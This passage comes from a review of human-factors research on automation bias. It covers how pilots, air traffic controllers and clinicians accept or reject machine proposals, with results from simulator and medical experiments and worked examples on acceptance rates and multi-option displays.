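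An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguishes two kinds of problem. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, either because it breaks a rule or another constraint on the flight or because it is impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. (Conflict here does not mean two aircraft getting too close.) In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

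The pilots often failed to notice these problems, so they did not stop the machine. They did worst on implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the machine and to the difficulty pilots had predicting what it would do.

An example from Olson shows why prediction matters. A controller moves an arriving aircraft to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the change in the flight-management computer. The computer accepts the new runway but also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, because its designers assumed that a new runway usually means a landing from the opposite direction. The controller still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. A pilot who checks only the runway will find it correct and may then fly through one of the deleted limits.

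Making consent easier can also remove a step that would have helped pilots catch a mistake. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently part of the same research, in which one system loaded clearances into the cockpit computers automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slower to intervene because they had lost track of their altitude, and some tried to diagnose an autopilot fault. Entering the assigned altitude by hand would have given them another chance to compare it with the altimeter.

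Refusing a proposal may also take more work than accepting it. Olson cites a survey in which more than 75 per cent of the problems that glass-cockpit pilots reported with overriding automation came from the difficulty of reprogramming it. Outside aviation, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The task was simple and little was at stake, but the same imbalance exists when accepting a route takes one button press and replacing it takes ten entries.

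The Boeing 757 experiment shows that consent is a weak safeguard, but not that asking for consent makes pilots perform worse. More of them might have erred with a machine that acted without asking.

### Time pressure

According to earlier research that Olson summarises, people deciding in a hurry use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to what seems most important, and stay with one strategy. A hurried captain might therefore check only the fuel and turbulence for a proposed detour.

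The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how quickly experts can accept a poor proposal. The crew had accepted an unexpected clearance for a straight-in approach, which left them little time to prepare. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered only "R" in the flight-management computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles away. The aircraft began to turn back the way it had come. According to Olson, the crew took almost a minute to realise this, while descending among mountains. The poor route resulted partly from their own entry, but they had too little time to compare it with the one they wanted.

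Olson and Sarter found the same effect in a controlled experiment, in which Boeing 757 pilots missed more of the planted problems under time pressure. The experiment does not show how much worse a decision becomes when a professional follows bad advice in a hurry. The best recent figures on that come from medicine.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later estimated the same images with an AI program's figure beside them. In each session, they had a time limit for half of the images. The limit did not increase how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. But with the limit, the experts relied more on the program, and their answers were farther from the truth when it misled them.

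Time pressure can increase or reduce people's reliance on a machine, and Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment showing each effect. One possible reason for the reduction is that reading and understanding advice takes time. A controller who already has a turn in mind may issue it without waiting for the computer's solution, whereas one who has not yet thought about the conflict would save time by accepting that solution.

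### A proposal that arrives before the person has a plan

The flight-planning study shows the effect of an early proposal most directly, because pilots who saw a complete route at the start hardly asked where the storm might go. A diversion study by Zhang and colleagues adds some support from a more realistic task. In it, 32 professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions using different versions of an aid. One version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another made no recommendations but marked possible limitations at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, starting during normal flight.

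Zhang and colleagues found that pilots with the continuous hints thought more about matters beyond the system's limits. Pilots decided faster when they had both the hints and the recommendations. Zhang and colleagues had also predicted less overreliance, but do not list it among their main findings. The evidence that early thinking changes how pilots reason is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops them from choosing a bad airport.

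Psychologists call the pull of a first piece of information anchoring. When the decision is a number, they can measure this pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is the distance they move towards it, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent tumour cells, a program gives 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The program's influence grew under time pressure, though the first estimate always counted for slightly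 more.

A large weight on the program's answer is not necessarily a mistake, although they describe it as anchoring bias. If the person's and the program's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives the program a weight of σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²), where σ is the typical size of the person's error and τ that of the program's. This weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate and 0.8 if the program's errors are half as large. A weight near one half is therefore a sign of undue influence only if the program is less accurate than the expert. In this experiment, the program improved the experts' performance overall.

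A captain cannot average their own route with the proposed one, because the average of a route west of a storm and a route east of it may go through the storm. A pilot who gives a proposal somewhat too much weight will often make the same choice they would have made anyway, but will choose the wrong route when the decision is close.

An early suggestion can also get the blame for a mistake that people would have made without it. In a randomised simulation from 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw an AI system's suggested diagnosis while they were still talking to the patient. When the suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). Other physicians worked alone while the AI ran in the background, and they arrived at its wrong diagnosis without seeing it in 19 of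 47 consultations (40 per cent).

Many doctors also misjudged the cases that the program got wrong. The display could account only for the difference of about 16 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The case of S6, the pilot who drew his own route between the two Texas storms, illustrates why aviation studies need the same comparison.

### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for its weaknesses first. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who monitored instruments using an imperfect computer aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others.

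Holding experts accountable for one part of their job can draw their attention away from the rest. A controller who is accountable only for delays has little reason to spend half a minute checking whether a proposed turn is safe, because checking adds delay.

Accountability had no significant effect on the pilots in the engine-fire experiment, perhaps because licensed pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. The SPECTRA controllers paid more attention to clashes with the machine when they had to decide which conflicts the machine would handle, but this changed their task as well as their responsibility.

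### Whether expertise protects

Flying hours made no apparent difference in the flight-planning experiment. Few other aviation studies have compared experts and novices who received wrong proposals, so the following figures come from medicine.

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

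| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 36.8 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so an audit of ordinary cases would have shown little benefit from experience. The most experienced group was much better at resisting wrong advice but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The comparison overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

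Experts do not always show good judgement when they reject advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI system's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the system's diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for residents, doctors still in specialist training. But in the 26 cases where professors rejected the system's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right only 11 times.

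*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision for a wrong one even though the AI suggestion was correct. Experience seems to make people more willing to disagree with a machine, which helps only when the machine is wrong.

Whether experts accept poor proposals may depend as much on the setting as on the person. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without the bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, and where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. This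 is encouraging for pilots and controllers, but the comparison does not separate the effects of knowledge and motivation, since experts doing their own work have more of both.

An operator also needs to know the machine's weaknesses, which takes different expertise from knowing about storms or traffic. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an ethnographic study of UK controllers, found that they work safely with current tools that are not dependable in all circumstances. Controllers learn from daily use, and from colleagues on the same watch, when a tool's output is relevant and when they need a workaround. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly concludes that controllers continually assess how far they can trust their tools.

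Experts need to see a machine fail often enough to learn when its proposals are poor. A controller who gets conflict alerts several times a day for aircraft already turning apart will learn when to ignore them. But if a route program goes wrong once in a thousand flights, a particular captain may never see enough failures to learn from them. Twenty years of experience with storms is not enough, because the captain also has to know that the program treats the forecast as certain.

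### Whether training helps

If operators rarely experience a machine's failures, instructors can try to include some in training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system, and exposed some of them to rare failures of the decision aid. Those students later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but their checks were still incomplete, and the training did not rule out following a wrong diagnosis.

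Warning people about automation bias has had mixed results. In an experiment with students working alone or in pairs, Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that training about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed but did not help them notice events the computer had failed to report. Trained students can apply the lesson when an instruction appears on the screen, but they get no such prompt when the computer misses an event.

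Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) and found that neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify automated information had an effect. Two-person crews made automation bias errors about as readily as pilots flying alone.

This discouraging result is the most relevant one for airlines, but it concerns general warnings, whereas the training in the process-control experiment let people see the aid fail. A captain who has watched a route program send a simulated flight between two merging storms might remember to check for that fault. No one appears to have tested this with airline crews.

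### Professionals who changed a correct judgement

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 recorded people's judgements before an AI system gave its advice. The ones that studied professionals were all in medicine, and there seem to be no equivalent experiments with pilots or controllers.

In the pathology experiment, about 7 per cent of the AI consultations turned a correct estimate into a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical research found rates between 6 and 11 per cent. But their participants made the two estimates two weeks apart, and experts sometimes change their answers over that time even without advice. A group that repeated the task without the program would have shown how much of the 7 per cent was ordinary inconsistency.

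The ear study shows this is a real concern. In 46 of 1,300 assessments, clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI system's answer. In 33 of these, the system's answer matched the clinician's correct diagnosis, so the clinician could not have been following wrong advice. Clinicians therefore followed wrong advice in at most 13 of these cases, or 1 per cent of all assessments. They also corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the system's answers.

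The one per cent figure understates the effect of wrong advice, because in most of the 1,300 assessments there was no correct judgement for it to overturn. The published counts allow a better estimate. Clinicians who rejected the system's diagnosis were right in 33 cases. In up to 14 of those they may have switched to a third diagnosis, so they had kept a correct first diagnosis in 19 to 33 cases. Adding the 13 cases in which clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis makes 32 to 46 in which the clinician was initially right and the system wrong. Clinicians abandoned the correct answer in 28 to 41 per cent of these.

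A designer who relies on experts to catch a machine's rare errors needs to know how often experts accept a proposal when it is poor. The share of all proposals that are both poor and accepted is low mainly because the machine is usually right.

A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also recorded answers before and after the advice. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, so the qualified participants were less affected. On these figures, feedback that was right only 27 per cent of the time would still improve average accuracy. But this average gives every mistake the same weight, so it is a poor guide for air traffic control, where a single wrong turn could cause a collision.

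Recording a judgement first may make people defend it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The participants were not experienced officers, and their situation differs from that of a captain who sees a proposed route before thinking about the weather and so has no first answer to defend.

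The table sets out the evidence for each condition.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks | People miss more machine failures | Strong for missed failures, weak for accepted proposals | Volunteers |
| Long or steady record | People check less and miss more failures | Moderate; mostly missed failures | Controllers, volunteers |
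| Consent-only interface | Pilots often approve faulty actions | Moderate as a sign that consent is a weak safeguard; no comparison with a machine that acts unasked | Boeing 757 pilots |
| Time pressure | Pilots miss more problems; experts lean more on advice | Moderate; results outside aviation conflict | Boeing 757 pilots, pathologists |
| Proposal before own plan | People think less about what the machine leaves out | Strong for the change in thinking, weak for poorer choices | Airline pilots, physicians |
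| Accountability | Fewer errors among students, no significant effect among pilots | Mixed | Students, airline pilots |
| Expertise in the field | Less acceptance of wrong advice in medicine, no apparent effect among pilots | Moderate in medicine, weak in aviation | Radiologists, other clinicians, airline pilots |
| Training | More checking and fewer wrong instructions followed among students, no effect of warnings among aircrews | Mixed; nobody appears to have tested practice with failures on aircrews | Students, professional aircrews |

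## Why controllers also reject sound proposals

Controllers also make the opposite error of rejecting machine proposals that would have worked. The SPECTRA controllers had good reason to refuse a turn that ignored a third aircraft, but in a later simulator experiment, controllers rejected about a third of the proposals even though all of them were safe. These controllers were not simply deferring to the machine or always choosing the option that saved effort.

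In his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) notes that several attempts to introduce programs that solve conflicts have failed because controllers would not accept them. He attributes this to the programs solving conflicts differently from the people who have to use them.

### A match with the particular controller

Suppose two aircraft are on course to meet at a right angle. Under the international rules of the air, the aircraft with the other on its right gives way. Many controllers ignore this rule and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, because that solution needs little monitoring afterwards. Others turn both aircraft slightly, so that neither flies far off its route. A program may pick any of these solutions, depending on how its designers weighted distance, fuel and the number of instructions.

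Strategic conformance is the match between a machine's solution and a particular controller's own way of solving the problem. A proposed turn can therefore match one controller's approach but not a colleague's. Westin's definition also includes the machine's apparent reasoning, but a controller sees only the proposed turn and has to guess the reasons.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

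Earlier projects had tried to build programs that solve conflicts as controllers do, but could not guarantee a match. Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn instead recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as the computer's. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) first reported the experiment, and the thesis describes it in more detail.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve were working en-route controllers, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower. Most were qualified professionals, but the group averaged only two and a half years of experience.

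In the first week, each controller handled sixteen short traffic scenarios without help. These were four scenarios, each shown at four angles with renamed points, so the controllers unknowingly solved each conflict four times. The researchers spent two weeks turning the recordings into proposals, and then the controllers returned. Half the proposals repeated the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and half came from a colleague who had solved it differently. The researchers told the controllers that every proposal would resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

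| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Agreement rating, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were statistically significant. If the controllers had approved proposals without looking, they would have accepted both kinds equally often, so they evidently judged the proposals, and did so within seconds.

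The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions when these were later presented to them as proposals (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61). In the debriefings, they said they had not recognised any of the proposals as their own. A controller's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is poor, since the same controller may have chosen that solution a few weeks earlier.

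### Why they disagreed with themselves

The most likely reason is that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way every time. Westin analysed the unaided solutions from the first week and found 20 different ones among 64 attempts at one scenario, and 32 among 63 at another. He counted controllers as consistent if they followed the same pattern at least three times out of four. In one scenario, all sixteen consistently sent the same aircraft ahead of the other. In another, only one of the sixteen was consistent about which aircraft to instruct, whether to change its heading or speed, and in which direction.

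Controllers thus had fairly stable ideas about which aircraft should go first, at least in some scenarios, but varied in how they achieved that order. A controller who liked the general plan but wanted a smaller turn had to reject the proposal and enter the new turn by hand. Some of the 64 rejections may have been small corrections of this kind.

Others may have been improvements, because the scenarios kept running after the controller resolved the conflict. A controller could see that a turn was larger than necessary and choose differently next time. All the proposals were safe, but some involved longer detours, and rejecting one of these could be good judgement.

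In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn also tested whether controllers reject advice because it comes from a machine. They told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from another controller and others from a computer. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 proposals. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own way of working, although the solutions were the same under both labels. This suggests a mild preference for human advice, but the preference had no visible effect on which proposals they accepted.

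Two of the five controllers endorsed the statement that they had accepted proposals they disagreed with, which is rare direct testimony of knowing acceptance. The experiment also collected almost all the data needed to test for knowing acceptance, because controllers had to rate their agreement with each proposal before accepting or rejecting it. But those ratings were generally high, which does not fit what the two controllers said afterwards. Since every proposal was safe, the two had probably given up a preference rather than a safety margin.

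A third possibility is that controllers reject proposals when they cannot see the reasons for them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, tested this with nine trainees and two displays. One showed which headings would lead to a conflict at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for all its possible speeds. The trainees found the fuller display easier to understand, but it made no difference to how many proposals they accepted. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on someone else's, a difference that could easily be chance.

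The samples are too small for either experiment to rule out its explanation. Inconsistency has better support, because the researchers observed it directly in the sixteen controllers who rejected their own solutions.

### More acceptance in busy traffic

The Shannon controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of proposals in the busier scenarios and 57.0 per cent in the quieter ones. Westin considers two explanations: controllers in a hurry may have stopped evaluating proposals too early, or controllers with time to spare may have looked for something they liked better. If the second explanation is right, both rates could be sensible, because looking for a small improvement is more worthwhile when no other aircraft are waiting.

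The scenarios may also explain part of the difference. In the two busy ones, controllers agreed most about which aircraft should pass first, so a colleague's solution would usually have produced a familiar arrangement of traffic, even if it used a different turn.

All the proposals were safe, so even a controller who accepted every one without looking would have caused no loss of separation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether busy controllers had become less critical.

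### Being similar does not make a proposal good

If controllers prefer solutions like their own, a designer can raise acceptance by building an aid that imitates them. Westin warns that this can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs. An aid trained on a controller who tends to overlook climbing traffic may propose turns that fail to account for it, and the controller will find them natural. Close imitation could therefore make the controller and the aid worse at catching each other's mistakes, because they would make the same ones, even as working together feels better.

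Westin and colleagues suggest using conformance mainly when an aid is new. The aid would at first solve conflicts much as the controller does, then gradually introduce better solutions as the controller came to trust it. But the controller would have learned to trust the aid on familiar solutions, and the unfamiliar ones need the most checking.

Later research moved from replays to systems that learn. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes MAHALO, a European project that spent two years studying how artificial intelligence and machine learning could affect controllers' performance. In simulations with controllers, the project varied the conformance of the models and the transparency of their solutions, meaning how much the display helped controllers understand them. The two may partly substitute for each other, since controllers may need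 less explanation of a solution they would have chosen anyway.

Unlike a replay, a learning system has to predict what a controller would do in a conflict the controller has never solved. If a controller turns the first aircraft in half of similar conflicts and the second in the other half, the system has no single preference to learn. The Shannon results suggest that the system could learn which aircraft a controller prefers to send ahead more reliably than it could learn the exact turn.

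Varying conformance and transparency can show which proposals controllers find acceptable. Researchers also have to vary the quality of the proposals to find out whether controllers accept the right ones.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose two controllers each receive 100 proposals, 80 sound and 20 poor. Other controllers have agreed in advance which are which. In the invented results below, a hit is a poor proposal the controller rejects, a miss is a poor one the controller accepts, and a false rejection is a sound one the controller rejects.

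| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Hits, out of 20 poor proposals | 16 | 4 |
| Misses, out of 20 poor proposals | 4 | 16 |
| False rejections, out of 80 sound proposals | 4 | 16 |
| Sound proposals accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |

Controllers A and B both accept 80 per cent of the proposals. A rejects most of the poor ones and few of the sound ones, whereas B rejects a fifth of each, which is no better than rejecting a fifth of all proposals at random. An acceptance rate of 80 per cent therefore doesn't show whether a controller is complacent or has good judgement.

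Counting only hits would be misleading too. If B became more suspicious and rejected half of all proposals at random, B's hits would rise from 4 to 10. A researcher who used only poor proposals would report an improvement, but B would also be rejecting 40 sound proposals and would be no better at telling poor proposals from sound ones.

Psychologists separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say no. A common measure of the ability is:

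d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and about 84 per cent becomes 1. Controller A has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-rejection rate of 5 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Controller B has 20 per cent for both, which gives a d′ of 0, and it would still be 0 if B rejected half of the poor proposals and half of the sound ones.

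The Shannon experiment provides only half of this measure because all its proposals were safe. Controllers rejected 175 of the 512, or 34 per cent. The flight-planning experiment also included a poor proposal. Pilots in the automatic group followed the computer less often when its route was poor, so as a group they did discriminate between good and poor proposals. But because there was only one poor proposal, the experiment can't show whether they would have caught others or whether something peculiar to that route put them off.

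The choice of poor proposals also matters, because controllers solve conflicts so differently. A turn that sends an aircraft into a third aircraft's path would count as poor, but a turn that adds a few miles would count only if the controllers had agreed beforehand that the extra distance mattered.

Rejections are hard to interpret in daily operations because poor proposals are rare. If one proposal in a hundred is poor, 10,000 proposals will include 100 poor ones and 9,900 sound ones. At the rates in the table, Controller A would reject 80 of the poor proposals and 495 of the sound ones. About 86 per cent of A's rejections would be mistaken, even though A is good at telling the two apart. A manager who reviewed only the rejections might conclude that A is prejudiced against the machine and press A to accept more proposals.

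Researchers also need about 100 poor proposals to estimate the share that controllers catch to within 10 percentage points. If one proposal in a hundred is poor, that would take 10,000 proposals, so a simulator study has to include poor ones far more often than they would occur in service. But people watch a machine more closely when they see it fail, so controllers in such a study will probably catch a larger share than they would at work.

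## Whether several proposals work better than one

In nearly all of these experiments, pilots and controllers judged one machine proposal at a time. In their 1994 paper, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer instead work out the best route in each class, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and let the pilot choose between them. They did not test this design, and they presented its benefits as speculation.

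### The suggestion and its caution

In Layton and colleagues' experiment, pilots who drew their own routes often missed the efficient one, and pilots who received a finished route thought less about the storm. If the computer generated several routes, it would do the searching, but the pilot would have to look at how the weather differed between them in order to choose. The researchers hoped this would lead pilots to ask, as those who drew their own routes had, which route would be better if the forecast was wrong.

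They also thought seeing several routes might encourage pilots to weigh each one as a whole instead of rejecting it for a single fault.

They cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one that the computer had not found, or fail to notice that the computer had suggested a poor one. They therefore wanted pilots to keep the tools for drawing their own routes even when the computer offered some. The pilots' disagreement in Case 4 was another reason.

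Case 3 gives some reason to doubt the suggestion. Several pilots in the automatic group had a route on each side of the storms, which is close to what the new design would have given them, and still took the poor eastern one. However, they had seen the eastern route first, and a display that opened with both routes would have removed that advantage.

The design also needs a rule for what counts as a class. An isolated storm gives two classes, because a route passes it on one side or the other. A second storm beyond the first makes four, because a route can pass each storm on either side. Five scattered storms can give as many as 32. In weather like that of Case 3, the program could show only a few of the possible classes, and its rule for picking them would determine whether the pilot saw a good route.

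### Why a choice might make people check again

A pilot who receives one route can accept it as soon as he finds nothing wrong with it. If he receives two routes, with neither marked as preferred, he may find nothing wrong with either. He can fly only one, so he needs a reason to choose it over the other. Looking for that reason could bring back the checking that Hoc called mutual control.

This would not necessarily have helped A9, who already had two routes and rejected the western one because of turbulence. A choice of routes helps only if the pilot looks for faults in both.

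Offering several proposals also makes it quicker to reject any one of them. The controller who suspected that a smaller turn would save 40 seconds was right to accept the computer's turn, because working out her own would have delayed three other flights by a total of 90 seconds. If the smaller turn were already on the screen and took five seconds to read, the total delay would fall to 15 seconds, and she should choose it. She also wouldn't have to enter it by hand.

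Offering several proposals may also reduce the work of justifying a decision. A captain who picks the second route on a list has not refused a proposal, so he would not have to write the report an airline might require for a refusal.

Finally, a comparison can show the disadvantages of each option. The Flight-Planning Test Bed did this in part. It could hold four routes at once, and a panel listed the arrival time, flying time, remaining fuel and total distance for each. In one screen that Layton and colleagues reproduce, the two quickest of the four routes differ by three minutes and 268 pounds of fuel. The panel did not give the distance from each route to the nearest storm, so a pilot who relied on it would have seen how much time and fuel a wider detour used but not how much farther it kept the plane from the storm.

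Comparing options draws attention to how they differ, so it is most useful when a program's weakness affects only some of them. In the three-aircraft example, a program that leaves out BAW678 may propose only the turn that sends AFR124 towards it. If the program also lists the turn for BAW456, a controller who has BAW678 in mind can pick the safe turn at once.

### Faults that a list leaves in place

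Sometimes every option has the same weakness. The shortest way round an obstacle runs along its edge, so a program that looks for the shortest route clear of a forecast storm will return one route close to the storm's northern edge and another close to its southern edge. A pilot who compares the two may choose correctly between north and south without seeing a route that leaves more room. In Case 1, six of the ten sketching pilots chose a route with more room. The program would offer one only if its designer made it vary the margin as well as the side.

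In Case 3, the model could mislead in a different way. The poor route, to the east, was the only one that met the Test Bed's strict limits on turbulence and precipitation, so if the display had shown the best route on each side, the computer's figures would have made the poor one look better.

If the computer ranks its options, the top-ranked one can become the default. A captain who sees "1" beside a route may ask only whether it is acceptable, as if it were the only one. An unranked list avoids this but leaves out useful information when there are good grounds for ranking one route above the others. Even without numbers, the layout can suggest a default, because one route has to be at the top of the list or in the brightest colour.

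Extra options take time to read. The Shannon controllers, who had 15 seconds to respond, took an average of five to six seconds to judge a single proposed turn. At that rate, judging three turns one after another would take 15 to 18 seconds. Controllers might compare three turns faster on a map, but they would still have less time for their other aircraft. They have the least time to spare in heavy traffic, when the help is most valuable.

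The options may also be too alike. If three routes all go north and differ only by a few miles near one navigational fix, the pilot learns nothing from them about the southern side and may come to see north as the only sensible direction.

The set of options a system shows can influence the decision even when every figure on the screen is correct. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choosing between two products were more likely to pick one of them when the researchers added a third that was clearly worse than that one but not clearly worse than the other. Adding a slightly longer version of the eastern route could similarly have made the original look better. Later studies found that this effect is much less dependable when people see pictures instead of numbers, so it may be weaker on a map than in a table of fuel and time figures.

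### When more proposals mean fewer poor choices

A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

P(poor choice) = g × w + (1 − g) × (1 − e)

Here g is the chance that the set of proposals contains a good option, w is the chance that the operator still chooses badly when it does, and e is the chance that the operator makes their own plan when the set contains no good option. A single proposal counts as a set of one, in which case w is the chance that the operator refuses a sound proposal and does something worse.

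Adding proposals should raise g. If each option independently had a 70 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one of two was good would be 91 per cent. But more options can raise w, because they are harder to compare, and fixation on the set lowers e. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | g | w | e | Chance of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.155 |
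| Several, easy to compare | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.105 |
| Several, hard to compare | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.195 |
| Several with the same flaw | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.215 |

With one proposal, the operator chooses badly in 15.5 cases out of 100. In 12 of these, the proposal is poor and the operator does not replace it. Several proposals that are easy to compare reduce the total to 10.5 when w is 0.05. If w rises to 0.15, the total becomes 19.5, which is worse than with one proposal. The two designs lead to equally many bad choices when w is about 0.106.

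In this example, fixation does less harm than confusion. Even if operators never looked beyond the list (e = 0), several easily compared proposals would lead to a poor choice only 14.5 per cent of the time. If all the proposals share a flaw, however, g stays at 0.7 and the operator is less likely to make their own plan, so the extra proposals only do harm.

Ranking the options can also cancel the benefit of offering several. Suppose the top option is good in 70 cases out of 100 and a lower one is good in another 20. An operator who takes the top option whenever the list contains a good one will choose badly in 20 of the 90 cases where a good option is listed, so w is about 0.22. With e still at 0.4, the chance of a poor choice is 26 per cent.

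The formula counts every plan that operators make for themselves as good, but S6 made a poor one when he drew his own route between the two Texas storms. The formula also ignores time and treats all poor choices as equally serious. Still, it shows that an experiment needs some sets with no good option. Without them, researchers can measure w but learn nothing about e, which Layton and colleagues warned could fall.

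### A full list, a short list and a single answer

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a well-known scale of automation that depends partly on how many options the computer offers. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At the next it offers a full set of alternatives, then it narrows the set to a few, and then it recommends one. If more automation makes people less critical, they should resist bad advice best when given the full set and worst when given a single recommendation.

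Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested these steps in 2007, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units to attack them. In different conditions, a decision aid gave them a full list of possible pairings, a short list or only the pairing it rated best. In another condition, the computer organised the relevant information without recommending anything. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one part of the experiment and 60 per cent in the other.

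People decided faster with correct advice than with no help. When an aid that was usually right gave wrong advice, all three kinds of decision aid reduced accuracy more than organised information did. When the aids were less reliable, both decision aids and organised information worsened performance if they were wrong.

These results don't support the idea that a list protects people when a single answer doesn't. A complete list always contains the good option, so it can mislead people only by favouring another one. In the formula, g was 1 for the full list, and the wrong advice had its effect through w. People most likely treated the favoured option much as they would have treated a single proposal.

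The experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the three aids. The researchers recorded accuracy, speed, performance on a second task, and ratings of workload and trust, but not what people looked at before they decided. The task was to match units quickly, which is very different from comparing two routes round a storm with several minutes to spare. Rovira and her colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee a reliable decision aid to give people organised information or tools for inspecting the raw data.

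### NASA's diversion planner

NASA developed a more elaborate list for crews who have to divert. Its Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends several airports and ranks them by factors such as weather, fuel and the services available. In the full version, a table shows how each airport rates on each factor, and sliders above it set the weight of each factor. A pilot who wants to give medical help more weight than the program gives it can move that slider and ask for a new set of options.

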